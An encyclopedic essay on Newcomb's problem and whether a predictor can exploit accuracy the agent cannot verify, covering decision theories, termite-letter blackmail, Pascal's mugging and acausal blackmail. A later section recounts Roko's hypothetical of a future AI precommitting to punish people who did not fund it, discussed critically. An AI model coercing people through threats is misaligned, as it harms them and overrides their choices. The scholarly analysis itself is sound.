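# Whether a predictor can exploit an accuracy that the predicted agent cannot verify

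## Newcomb's problem and what the agent is unable to check

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, in 1969. In the usual version today, an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The predictor has gone by the time she chooses, and nothing she does can change the contents.

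| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. But an accurate predictor makes two of the four cells rare, so almost everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, and almost everyone who takes one leaves with a million. People disagree about the right choice. Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's tally of 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the puzzle. Of these, 89 favored one box, 37 favored both, and 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. Philosophers lean towards taking both. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one.

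Philosophers call a decision problem Newcomb-like when the payoff depends on something that is correlated with the choice but not caused by it, such as a prediction of the choice.

Nozick stipulated the agent's trust in the predictor. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) notes that his original wording gives the agent "enormous confidence" in the predictor, and turns this into a 90% record so that it can be used in calculations. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), the agent watches a thousand games in which the predictor is right every time. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the predictor has a 99% record and "claims" to have filled the box according to its forecast, which leaves some room for doubt. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) explicitly requires the agent to have evidence about the setup and the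 predictor's accuracy so strong that she ignores the possibility of a mistake. A real agent who met such a predictor would usually have to rely on someone's claim about its accuracy.

### Three theories of the choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Its followers take one box, because doing so is evidence that the million is probably there. The strength of that evidence depends on the predictor's accuracy, R, which is the probability that the prediction was correct given the agent's choice. One-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. At R = 0.9, Neal can expect $900,000 from one-boxing and $101,000 from two-boxing, and one-boxing stays ahead for any R above 0.5005.

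Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as taking the dependence of outcomes on acts "to be causal rather than merely evidential." Its followers take both boxes regardless of R, because the contents are already settled and taking the transparent box adds $1,000.

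Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of her. Agents who follow FDT take one box, because the procedure that produces their choice also produced the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees one display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure that the other will display the same answer for the same sum.

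EDT and FDT agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refrains from smoking because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The FDT agent treats the two problems differently because only the predictor contains a model of its reasoning.

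Being unable to verify the predictor affects the three kinds of agent to different degrees and for different reasons, because each needs to know different things about the predictor. An EDT agent needs to know that the forecast and the choice are correlated, whatever the cause. An FDT agent also needs to know that the correlation arises from something that represents her reasoning. A CDT agent who meets the boxes after the prediction doesn't need to know either.

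### Four things the agent may be unable to verify

To verify something about the predictor, in the sense that matters here, is to get evidence of its record, method or conduct that it could not have produced at will. The predictor's own assurance does not qualify. Four things may lie out of the agent's reach:

- That the predictor is accurate in general. Neal imagines one who bribes people to pose as past players and testify that it read them correctly.
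- That the accuracy holds for this agent. An oracle who is right about 99% of philosophy graduate students might, in another of Neal's examples, have no skill at all with the one student who used to be a military intelligence officer.
- That anyone made a prediction. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told people that an AI system had predicted their choice between two boxes, when no system had carried out any prediction.
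- That the payoff really depends on the prediction. A host could make an honest and accurate forecast, lock it in a drawer, and then fill the opaque box on the toss of a coin.

These can fail separately. The difference between accuracy in general and accuracy for this agent is the easiest to overlook, because a percentage seems to apply to everyone. Neal treats them as separate conditions. The first concerns the probability that an outside observer would assign based on the frequencies of past games. The second concerns the agent's own probability that the prediction is correct, given her choice and everything else she knows, including her history, her headache, and how her deliberation has gone so far. The expected values above require the agent's own probability. She can use the published figure instead only if nothing she knows about herself makes it a poor guide to her case. She might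 well suspect that she belongs to the unusual tenth of the population if the predictor is 90% accurate, but that suspicion is harder to maintain if it is 99.99% accurate.

In an older experiment, several of the four failed together. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told participants that a program developed at MIT had studied their earlier answers and had filled a box with points or left it empty, according to its forecast of their choice. They also gave participants a record in which 92% of people who took only that box had found points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both boxes. There was no such program. Neal guesses that the experimenters put the points in every time, to avoid controversy. If so, the participants were wrong about the accuracy, the existence of a prediction and the payoff rule, and they could not have discovered this from where they sat.

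### A track record and a method

Checking a predictor's track record means comparing its past forecasts with people's past choices. Yudkowsky's observer of a thousand games has done this about as thoroughly as anyone could, and still has no idea how the predictor makes its forecasts. To find out, an agent would have to check the method and learn what goes into the forecast, which could be an interview, a brain scan, a table of statistics, or a simulation that runs a model of the agent herself.

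A predictor's true record can be worthless to the agent if it combines the results for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose that 90 players in 100 take both boxes and that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It will be right 90 times in 100 without any skill, but it will be wrong about every one-boxer. R is then 1 for two-boxers and 0 for one-boxers, and nobody has ever found the million. The philosopher Isaac Levi made the general point in 1975 that "right 90% of the time" does not by itself fix the probability that the predictor foresaw one box given that the agent takes one, and Schmidtz and Wright repeat it in a note. A skeptical agent should ask for separate results for one-boxers and two-boxers.

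Checking the predictor's method can change what the agent ought to do. Schmidtz and Wright think that if she knows only that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers about $100,000, it is rational for her to take one box, since she cannot rule out that her choice somehow influences the contents. Once she is sure it has no influence, they think she should take both. On their view, checking the method can therefore remove her reason for one-boxing. An FDT agent who checked and found a faithful model of her own reasoning would instead see a reason to take one box.

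The problem can also disappear when the agent knows too much about how the prediction was made. Neal discusses a contestant who knows that the oracle asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what it contains.

### Who exploits whom

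Accuracy is worth money, and either party may try to collect it.

A predictor can use its accuracy to extract money from an agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each, of which the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right with probability 0.75, so the box the buyer picks contains money only a quarter of the time, and the seller's expected profit is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. An EDT agent makes this calculation and buys neither box. A CDT agent uses the probability she assigned to each box containing money before she decided. At least one box must contain money, so she has to assign one of them a probability of at least 0.5. That makes the box worth at least $1.50 to her, so she is willing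 to pay $1 for it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that both sides believe the 75% figure, but the CDT buyer's calculation does not use it. She would buy just as readily if she had never heard the figure, provided she believed that the seller had filled the boxes by the stated rule. A seller with any edge over chance can adjust the prize and still profit. The predictor therefore exploits an accuracy that the agent has not verified, although the agent has to take the payoff rule on trust.

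EDT agents can be exploited in a different way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory (2015)* presents a case called Evidential Blackmail, in which an artificial agent that trades stocks sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read the agent's source code predicts whether it would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money. If the agent receives the message and pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million; if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore favors paying, even though paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal and the $100 million is wasted. The scheme works only if the agent believes the message, so the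 case makes the researcher "renowned for honesty."

The agent can also profit by precommitting, which means fixing her later choice in advance so that others will respond to it. Yudkowsky imagines people who can make resolutions they cannot reconsider. If, before the predictor examines her, such a person resolves to take one box, the resolution causes the predictor to fill the box, so even a CDT agent has good reason to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an FDT agent needs no binding device, because she can adopt the best disposition on the spot.

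Several readers whose letters Gardner printed planned to try to settle on one box if the predictor was still watching, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. Both his reply and the readers' strategy assume that the predictor is accurate. An agent who commits to one box when the predictor is a fraud gives up $1,000 and may get nothing in return.

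Blackmail is hardest to check when the blackmailer never sends a message, as in acausal blackmail, where the threat is meant to work only through the victim's reasoning about what the threatener would do. LessWrong's article *Roko's basilisk*, named after a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes those who did not help create it, explains the idea with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows his source code exactly. She therefore knows that he will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not, so she seems to have a reason to pay.

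Few victims would have the source code. In acausal trade, the cooperative counterpart of such threats, the parties may lack "any direct evidence that the other exists," according to LessWrong's *Acausal trade*. An agent in that position cannot inspect a predictor's record or method, or tell whether anyone has modeled her or would act on the result.

There are four main views on whether a predictor can gain from an accuracy that the agent cannot verify, and whether the agent can gain by committing herself before such a predictor. One is that a small credence, or degree of belief, in the predictor is enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. Causal decision theorists answer that accuracy is irrelevant once the prediction has been made. A third view, mostly about threats, is that an unverifiable threat is a bluff, since the threatener wants the victim to believe it and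 has little reason to carry it out. The fourth is that an agent should adopt a good general policy for dealing with predictors and blackmailers, and that she then need not check each predictor she meets.

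## Whether a small credence in the predictor is enough

On the evidentialist view, an agent can have good reason to take only the opaque box even if she has never checked the predictor's accuracy and thinks it is probably a fraud. The opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one, so even a slight correlation between her choice and its contents can be worth more than the $1,000 she leaves behind.

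### How little credence an evidentialist needs

Start with an agent who doubts only the predictor's accuracy. Her threshold of 0.5005 comes from comparing the expected values of the two choices. One-boxing is ahead when

R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000.

Adding R × $1,000,000 to both sides gives 2R × $1,000,000 > $1,001,000. Dividing by $2,000,000 gives R > 0.5005, so the predictor has to be only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than a coin toss.

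Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the threshold in a more general form. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. Reliability here is the average of the agent's credence that the prediction is correct if she takes one box and her credence that it is correct if she takes both. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone therefore falls short, since its scores of 0 and 1 average only 0.5. Neal points out that in versions where the large prize is only ten times the small one, reliability must exceed 0.55.

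The formula uses the agent's own credences, so she needs an estimate, not a track record. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* illustrates this with the horse Red Cadeaux in the 2011 Melbourne Cup. Nobody could work out the horse's chances by counting its earlier wins in that race, because it had never run in it, and its other races had been in widely varying conditions against varying opponents. A bettor could still have a degree of belief that the horse would win, which is all that EDT requires.

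Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if R were only 0.6, even though EDT then values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one box.

Now suppose the agent also doubts that there is a predictor. Let p be her credence that a predictor with accuracy R filled the box by the stated rule. If that is false, suppose the box holds the million with some probability q that has nothing to do with her choice. Then:

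- One-boxing is worth p × R × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing is worth p × (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The q term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when p(2R − 1) > 0.001. At R = 0.9, the break-even p is 0.125%, or odds of 799 to 1 against the predictor being genuine. The table gives the break-even credence for other accuracies and for a much smaller prize.

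| Accuracy R, if the predictor is real | Break-even p with $1,000,000 at stake | Break-even p with $10,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.125% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 5% | none: two-boxing always wins |

The claim that a small credence is enough depends mostly on the size of the prize. It also assumes that the agent's choice gives her no evidence about whether the predictor is real, and that a one-boxer facing a fake predictor loses only the $1,000.

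The agent doesn't even need to believe that anybody made a prediction. Lewis argued that the million only needs to depend on some process that could have supported a prediction, and that another person in the same position can be that process. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people can each take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if the other doesn't take the thousand. Neither predicts anything, but if they think alike, each one's choice is evidence about the other's. For an evidentialist, p can cover any link of this kind.

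An EDT agent can have a reason to avoid checking. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version in which the experimenters will tell the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if they tell her, she will take both boxes whatever the opaque box contains, because her choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left the box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take one box and probably find the million. Under EDT, she should therefore pay the dollar. The case is about verifying the contents of the box rather than the predictor's accuracy, but it shows that information can have negative value for an EDT agent.

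The 0.125% figure is too low if she also has some credence, c, in a predictor that is just as accurate but rewards the opposite choice, filling the opaque box only for people it expects to take both. Credence in that predictor cancels an equal credence in the ordinary one, so the condition becomes (p − c)(2R − 1) > 0.001. If p = 1% and R = 0.9, one-boxing is better by $7,000 when c is zero and by $3,000 when c is 0.5%, but taking both boxes is better by $200 when c is 0.9%.

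An agent who has heard the ordinary rule presumably has some reason to think it more likely than its reverse. How a reported track record should change p is a harder problem. The formula requires very little credence, but if p is only a fraction of a percent, she is comparing two guesses about beings she has never met, and an error of a tenth of a percentage point in either guess can change the answer.

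### Why causal decision theorists ignore the predictor's accuracy

In Isaacs and Levinstein's formulation, EDT and CDT differ in a single term. Both weigh outcomes by their probability, but for facts that the act cannot influence, EDT uses the probability given the act and CDT uses the unconditional probability. The act cannot influence what is in the opaque box. So if m is the agent's overall credence that the million is there, CDT values one-boxing at m × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at m × $1,000,000 + $1,000. CDT therefore favors two-boxing by $1,000 whatever m is.

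The agent's views about the predictor may have influenced m, but m cancels. Suppose that p is 1%, R is 0.9, and a fake predictor fills the box half the time. EDT values one-boxing at $504,000 and two-boxing at $497,000. A CDT agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there values them at $500,000 and $501,000. She would still take both boxes if she then received proof that the predictor was right 99% of the time, or proof that it was a hoax. Lewis, who defended two-boxing, thought that an agent should take the thousand however good the predictor was, so on his view it makes no difference whether she can verify the predictor's accuracy.

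One-boxers usually answer that their side ends up richer. That answer is weaker when the predictor is unverified, because the agent has not seen anyone get rich. In the example just given, she believes there is a 99% chance that one-boxing will cost her $1,000. The evidentialist has to defend the $7,000 difference in expected value without being able to point to people who got rich by one-boxing.

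Yudkowsky and Soares object to the causal argument at an earlier step. Anyone who says that two-boxing is better in every case is imagining that the agent's action changes while the prediction stays the same. If the predictor works by modeling her, they argue, this is like imagining that one of two working calculators shows a different answer while the sum stays the same. They add that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories.

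This objection depends on what the predictor is, which is one of the things the agent can't verify. An FDT agent can use the same break-even formula as an EDT agent, but her p should leave out predictors that rely only on a statistical pattern. If she thinks most predictors work this way, she needs a larger credence in predictors overall before one-boxing has the higher expected payoff.

An ordinary threat does give a CDT agent something to verify, namely whether refusing would cause the harm. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a researcher who has written a virus that would crash the markets, costing the researcher and an artificial trading agent at least $150 million each. Once deployed, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and can predict the agent perfectly, so he deploys the virus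 only if he is sure that the agent will pay. He then sends the agent a message proving that he has deployed it. A CDT agent pays, because by then it must lose either $100 million or at least $150 million.

Let d be the agent's credence that refusing would cause a harm that paying would prevent. Leaving aside any loss beyond $150 million, CDT favors paying when d × $150 million exceeds $100 million, so d must be above two-thirds. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the demand is $1,000 and the damage is $1,000,000, so d must exceed only 0.1%. A CDT agent can therefore give in to an unlikely threat as readily as an EDT agent can, provided the threat is causal. The researcher's skill at prediction explains why he chose this victim but doesn't affect her calculation, so she should ask for proof of the virus but doesn't need proof of his skill.

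### The termite letter

Yudkowsky and Soares give a case, usually known as XOR blackmail, in which belief in a predictor leads an EDT agent to pay for nothing. It is a domestic version of the stock-trading case described earlier. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts how the owner would respond to a certain letter. The letter explains that the predictor knows the truth about the termites and has written to her because exactly one of these is the case:

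- The house is free of termites, and the owner will respond to the letter by paying $1,000.
- The house has termites, and the owner will respond by refusing.

XOR is the logician's "exclusive or," which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true. In a shorter version on LessWrong, signed EY (Yudkowsky's initials), the sender asserts that either the owner will pay or the building already has termites, but not both. EY dislikes the name because this isn't blackmail in the usual sense. The sender did not put the termites there and doesn't threaten to do anything.

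Suppose the sender is honest and never wrong, and the letter has arrived. An EDT agent pays, because she treats each act as evidence about which of the letter's statements is true. If she pays, the first must be true, so she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, the second must be true, and she loses $1,000,000.

A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot change whether the house has termites. An FDT agent also refuses, but she disagrees about what would have happened if she had paid. If the house turns out to be infested, the CDT agent thinks that paying would have left her with the letter, the termites and $1,000 less. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, this means imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if she were disposed to pay, the predictor would have foreseen it and never sent the letter, though the termites would still be there.

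What the owner's disposition does change is the circumstances in which she hears from the predictor:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Suppose 10 of a town's 1,000 houses have termites. If every owner would pay, the predictor writes to the 990 whose houses are clean and collects $990,000, while the 10 with termites hear nothing. If every owner would refuse, the predictor can honestly write only to the 10 with termites, and collects nothing. Either way, 10 houses have termites. Counting the risk of termites, an owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and an owner who would refuse loses $10,000. EY notes that the letter gives those who refuse a free and valuable warning, and suggests that a predictor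 might send some of these warnings to build credibility with the people who pay.

Evidentialists answer some cases of this type with the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defense", which holds that an agent who knows her own inclinations already has whatever evidence her act would provide. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help here. An EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge, who knows she is about to pay, still prefers paying, because if she received the letter and refused, that would be evidence that she has termites.

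### When the sender may be a fraud

The original letter comes from someone with a strong reputation for honesty. Most recipients would have no such assurance, so suppose the owner is unsure about the sender. Before any letter arrives, she has credence h that the sender is honest and accurate, and credence 1 − h that the sender is a fraud who mails the same letter to every house in town. She thinks there is a 1% chance of termites, whichever kind of sender it is.

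An EDT agent needs the probability of termites given the letter and each possible act. She can find it by listing the ways a letter could have reached her.

If she pays, there are three:

- The sender is honest and she has no termites: 0.99h.
- The sender is a fraud and she has termites: 0.01(1 − h).
- The sender is a fraud and she has no termites: 0.99(1 − h).

Only the second involves termites. Dividing it by the total of all three gives 0.01(1 − h)/(1 − 0.01h).

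If she refuses, the honest sender would have written only if she had termites, so the first item becomes 0.01h and the other two stay the same. She now has termites in two of the three cases, and the probability that she has them is 0.01/(1 − 0.99h).

At h = 0.5, the probability of termites is about 0.50% if she pays and 1.98% if she refuses. With a $1,000,000 loss at stake, the expected losses are about $5,025 and $19,802. Paying therefore looks about $14,800 better before the fee and $13,800 better after it. EDT favors paying whenever the gap between the two probabilities is more than 0.1 percentage points, which happens once h passes about 4.9%. An owner who is 95% sure that these letters are a scam is close to the point at which EDT favors paying.

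The break-even point is low even though the letter is strong evidence to a refuser that the sender is a fraud. An honest sender would write to only one refuser in a hundred, while the fraud writes to all of them. A refuser who began with h = 0.5 should therefore be 99% sure, after receiving the letter, that it came from the fraud. Under EDT, refusal is still bad news, because the remaining 1% chance that the sender is honest doubles her estimate of the risk of termites.

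Several assumptions drive these numbers:

- **The prior risk of termites.** If it is 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even value of h rises from about 5% to about 38%, because an honest letter to a refuser becomes much rarer.
- **The fraud's mailing list.** A fraud who writes to everyone makes a letter weak evidence of anything. If the fraud wrote to a random tenth of the town, the gap at h = 0.5 would grow from about $14,800 to about $99,000.
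- **When the owner forms her opinion of the sender.** Suppose h is her credence after reading the letter, and she holds it fixed whether she imagines paying or refusing. The gap is then simply h × $1,000,000, and EDT tells her to pay at any h above 0.1%.
- **The size of the demand.** In the stock-trading version the fee is two-thirds of the possible loss, and the prior risk of a scandal is only 0.4%. If the alternative to an honest researcher is a fraud who messages every trading agent, EDT favors paying only when h is above about 99.8%. That case really does need a researcher whose honesty is beyond doubt.

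So a small credence that the sender is honest and accurate is enough when the fee is tiny compared with the stakes and the bad news was already fairly likely. Under those conditions, a fraud who can't predict anyone can collect $1,000 from every EDT agent in town, because they give some credence to the sender being honest and accurate.

Better verification would not stop the EDT agent from paying. If she established beyond doubt that the sender was honest and infallible, the gap between paying and refusing would rise to $1,000,000, and she would still pay. Isaacs and Levinstein think the fault is in EDT, because an EDT agent will pay for good news even when the payment improves nothing. They show this with a case that has no external predictor.

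In Isaacs and Levinstein's case, captors toss a coin to decide whether to free John (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds a light flashes, red for tails and green for heads, and it is right 90% of the time. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round regardless of the coin. The captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. If he refuses to pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may have rigged the red light himself in the previous round, so it is weaker evidence, and his credence in torture falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though this only makes the light less informative and doesn't change whether he will be tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the figures depend on a disputed view of how someone who doesn't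 know which round he is in should treat evidence. If they are right, an EDT agent can waste money even when there is no predictor's record to check.

### Pascal's mugging

If a small credence can justify paying, a swindler can make up for being implausible by raising the stakes. If the rumored termite damage were $100 million, the break-even value of h would fall from about 5% to about 0.05%. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can see the thousand dollars but has only the host's word for the million. A host who promised a billion instead would lower the break-even credence at R = 0.9 to about one in 800,000.

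Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, named the general problem after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill a number of people. That number has more digits than there are atoms in the known universe, but it takes only a few symbols to write. Yudkowsky was worried about reasoners, including possible AI systems, that assign higher probabilities to simpler hypotheses. Because a short description can name an enormous number, the stakes can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. He did not think paying was rational, but said he had no satisfactory account of why not.

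Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a promise in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to return the next day with more than its contents. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he'll keep his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal replies that so large a payment is much less likely. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise he makes. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and the offer at 100 in expectation, so he hands the wallet over.

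One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that anyone could control an agent who reasons like this by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers, and that other people would learn this. An evidentialist has several possible answers.

One defense of EDT is that the problem is not specific to it. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal would cause the reward by handing over his wallet if the mugger were genuine, so a CDT agent with the same credences and values would hand it over too. This is a fair defense against causal decision theorists, but only a partial one. Both kinds of agent are exposed to strangers who claim to have the power to help or harm them, but EDT agents are also exposed to people like the termite sender, who claim only to know something.

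An evidentialist can also say that 0.125%, or 1 in 800, is not a tiny probability, since people take ordinary risks of that size seriously. She can one-box for a million dollars at odds of 1 in 800 and still refuse to base her decisions on odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion. But she would need to explain how small a probability must be before she can ignore it, and the termite fraud involves probabilities well above any plausible threshold.

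A better-developed answer is that credence should fall as the promise grows. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), Pascal refuses to name a probability until he has heard the reward. Pressed for a general rule, he says his credence in receiving x days of bliss is 1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), so the expected gain is less than a millionth of a day however large x is. The equivalent rule for Newcomb's problem would be that p shrinks at least as fast as the prize grows, so that a host gains nothing by promising a billion.

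The mugger answers this too, by introducing his boss, who says that for any promise of x days, 2 to the power of x colleagues are silently promising the same. Pascal's expected gain now has no upper limit, even after he divides it by a huge number to allow for his doubts about the colleagues. He can avoid this by adopting a credence that falls exponentially, but when the mugger asks what reason he has for the new rule, other than that it lets him keep his wallet, Pascal admits that he can't think of one.

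Hiller and Hasan prefer an answer that they call "many muggers," after the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods with conflicting demands. An agent may discount a very unlikely reward for handing over her wallet if there are many equally unlikely rewards, which nobody has mentioned, for keeping it. In the Newcomb formula, this amounts to saying that c is as large as p. Yudkowsky had already noted that when the stakes are vast, the possibilities must cancel exactly, since the slightest difference would outweigh everything else. Readers of his post disagreed about whether there is a difference. One saw no reason why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another replied that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance.

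## Why an unverifiable threat may be a bluff

Pascal's mugger tells his victim what he wants and what he will do, and she can ask how often people keep their word. In acausal blackmail, the threatener says nothing, so the victim has to work out for herself what the threat is and whether anyone would carry it out. Many people who have thought about such threats conclude that nobody would, because the threatener benefits from the victim's belief and gains nothing further by punishing her.

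### Alice with and without Bob's source code

Acausal blackmail seems to work in the case of Alice and Bob, where Alice knows Bob's source code before he exists. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Bob wants Alice to leave him $1,000. His punishment would be as bad for her as losing $10,000, and it would cost him $100 to carry out. His program punishes her if the money isn't there. Alice reads the program, sees that refusing would be worse for her than losing $1,000, and leaves the money, so Bob never has to spend the $100.

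Even a CDT agent in Alice's place would give in, because refusing would cause the punishment. Bob is the one who needs unusual reasoning, since Alice has already chosen by the time he runs and punishing her can't change that. As LessWrong points out, a Bob who followed CDT would therefore never punish anyone for a past decision, and Alice could see this in his code. Bob could reason differently under timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, or under updateless decision theory, a related theory from the cryptographer Wei Dai. He could regard Alice's accurate model of him as a second copy of his own program, so that whatever he decides about punishing her is also what she found when she read the code.

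Now take the code away. Alice can still imagine Bob and guess what he would like from her, but nothing she knows depends on whether he would really punish her. Say she leaves the money with probability x. Then:

- A Bob who does punish refusal expects x × $1,000 − (1 − x) × $100.
- A Bob who doesn't bother expects x × $1,000.

A Bob who doesn't punish expects (1 − x) × $100 more than a Bob who does, where x is the probability that Alice pays. If she has a 50% chance of paying, the Bob who doesn't punish expects $500 and the punisher expects $450. They expect the same amount only if Alice is certain to pay, because then neither ever has anyone to punish.

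Punishment was also costly and came too late in the original case, but Alice could read the code. If Bob had been unwilling to spend the $100, she would have noticed and he would have lost $1,000. When she can't read the code, he loses nothing by being unwilling to punish.

Suppose Alice has partial knowledge of whether Bob would really punish her, enough that she pays a real punisher 50% of the time and a pretender 40% of the time. The punisher now expects $450 and the pretender $400, so Bob has a reason to punish if he takes into account the link between his decision and her model of it. If she pays a pretender 48% of the time, the pretender expects $480 and Bob no longer has that reason. With these figures, he has a reason to punish only if her chance of paying is at least five percentage points higher when the threat is real. This difference in her chance of paying is her sensitivity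 to the truth about Bob. To call an acausal threat a bluff is to claim that the victim's sensitivity is too low to make punishing her worthwhile.

Alice is therefore safer if she can't verify the threat, even though checking normally protects people from fraud. Bob's only reason to make the threat real would be that she could check it.

### What Roko argued

On 23 July 2010, a user called Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong. The post discussed a benevolent future AI built to follow what Yudkowsky calls humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if their values had room to mature. Such an AI would aim to exist as soon as possible. Roko suggested that it might therefore have precommitted to punish people who knew about threats to humanity's survival but didn't give all their disposable income to reducing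 them, because the prospect of punishment would push people to give more. He thought the AI would single out those who had considered this very argument, since they had the best chance of modeling its code.

Roko was arguing against building this kind of AI, and he said the punishments would be unjust. Many later accounts reverse his position. According to LessWrong, the editors of RationalWiki, a website that did much to spread the story, thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's program when he was criticizing it.

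The argument is called a "basilisk," after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it supposedly puts the hearer in danger. Most of the site's users didn't believe the argument, but outsiders concluded that they did because Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* lists the users' disbelief among the points that retellings leave out. Yudkowsky later explained that he was shocked to see someone publish an idea they believed would harm readers. He thought Roko's own scenario was obviously wrong, but he worried about possible variants.

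Roko's AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't be "precommitted" to anything. By the time it exists, donors will already have given or not. The scheme can work only through what donors know in advance about the AI's code, and no donor has the code.

### Yudkowsky's answer and Raemon's

In a 2014 Reddit thread, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky first objected that a future agent would gain nothing by spending resources on punishment after the fact. He didn't rely on this objection alone, because it assumes CDT. Two CDT agents betray each other in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and Yudkowsky is one of many theorists who think rational agents can do better. A theory that lets them cooperate may also let a blackmailer carry out a threat.

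Yudkowsky's main objection is that the victim knows too little about the blackmailer. In LessWrong's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player nothing. Each player does best by being trusted and then defecting, so each must know a great deal about the other before cooperation is safe, even when both badly want it to succeed. A blackmailer defects by letting the victim believe in the punishment and never carrying it out. To rule that out, the victim would need to know very well how the blackmailer makes decisions. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to be.

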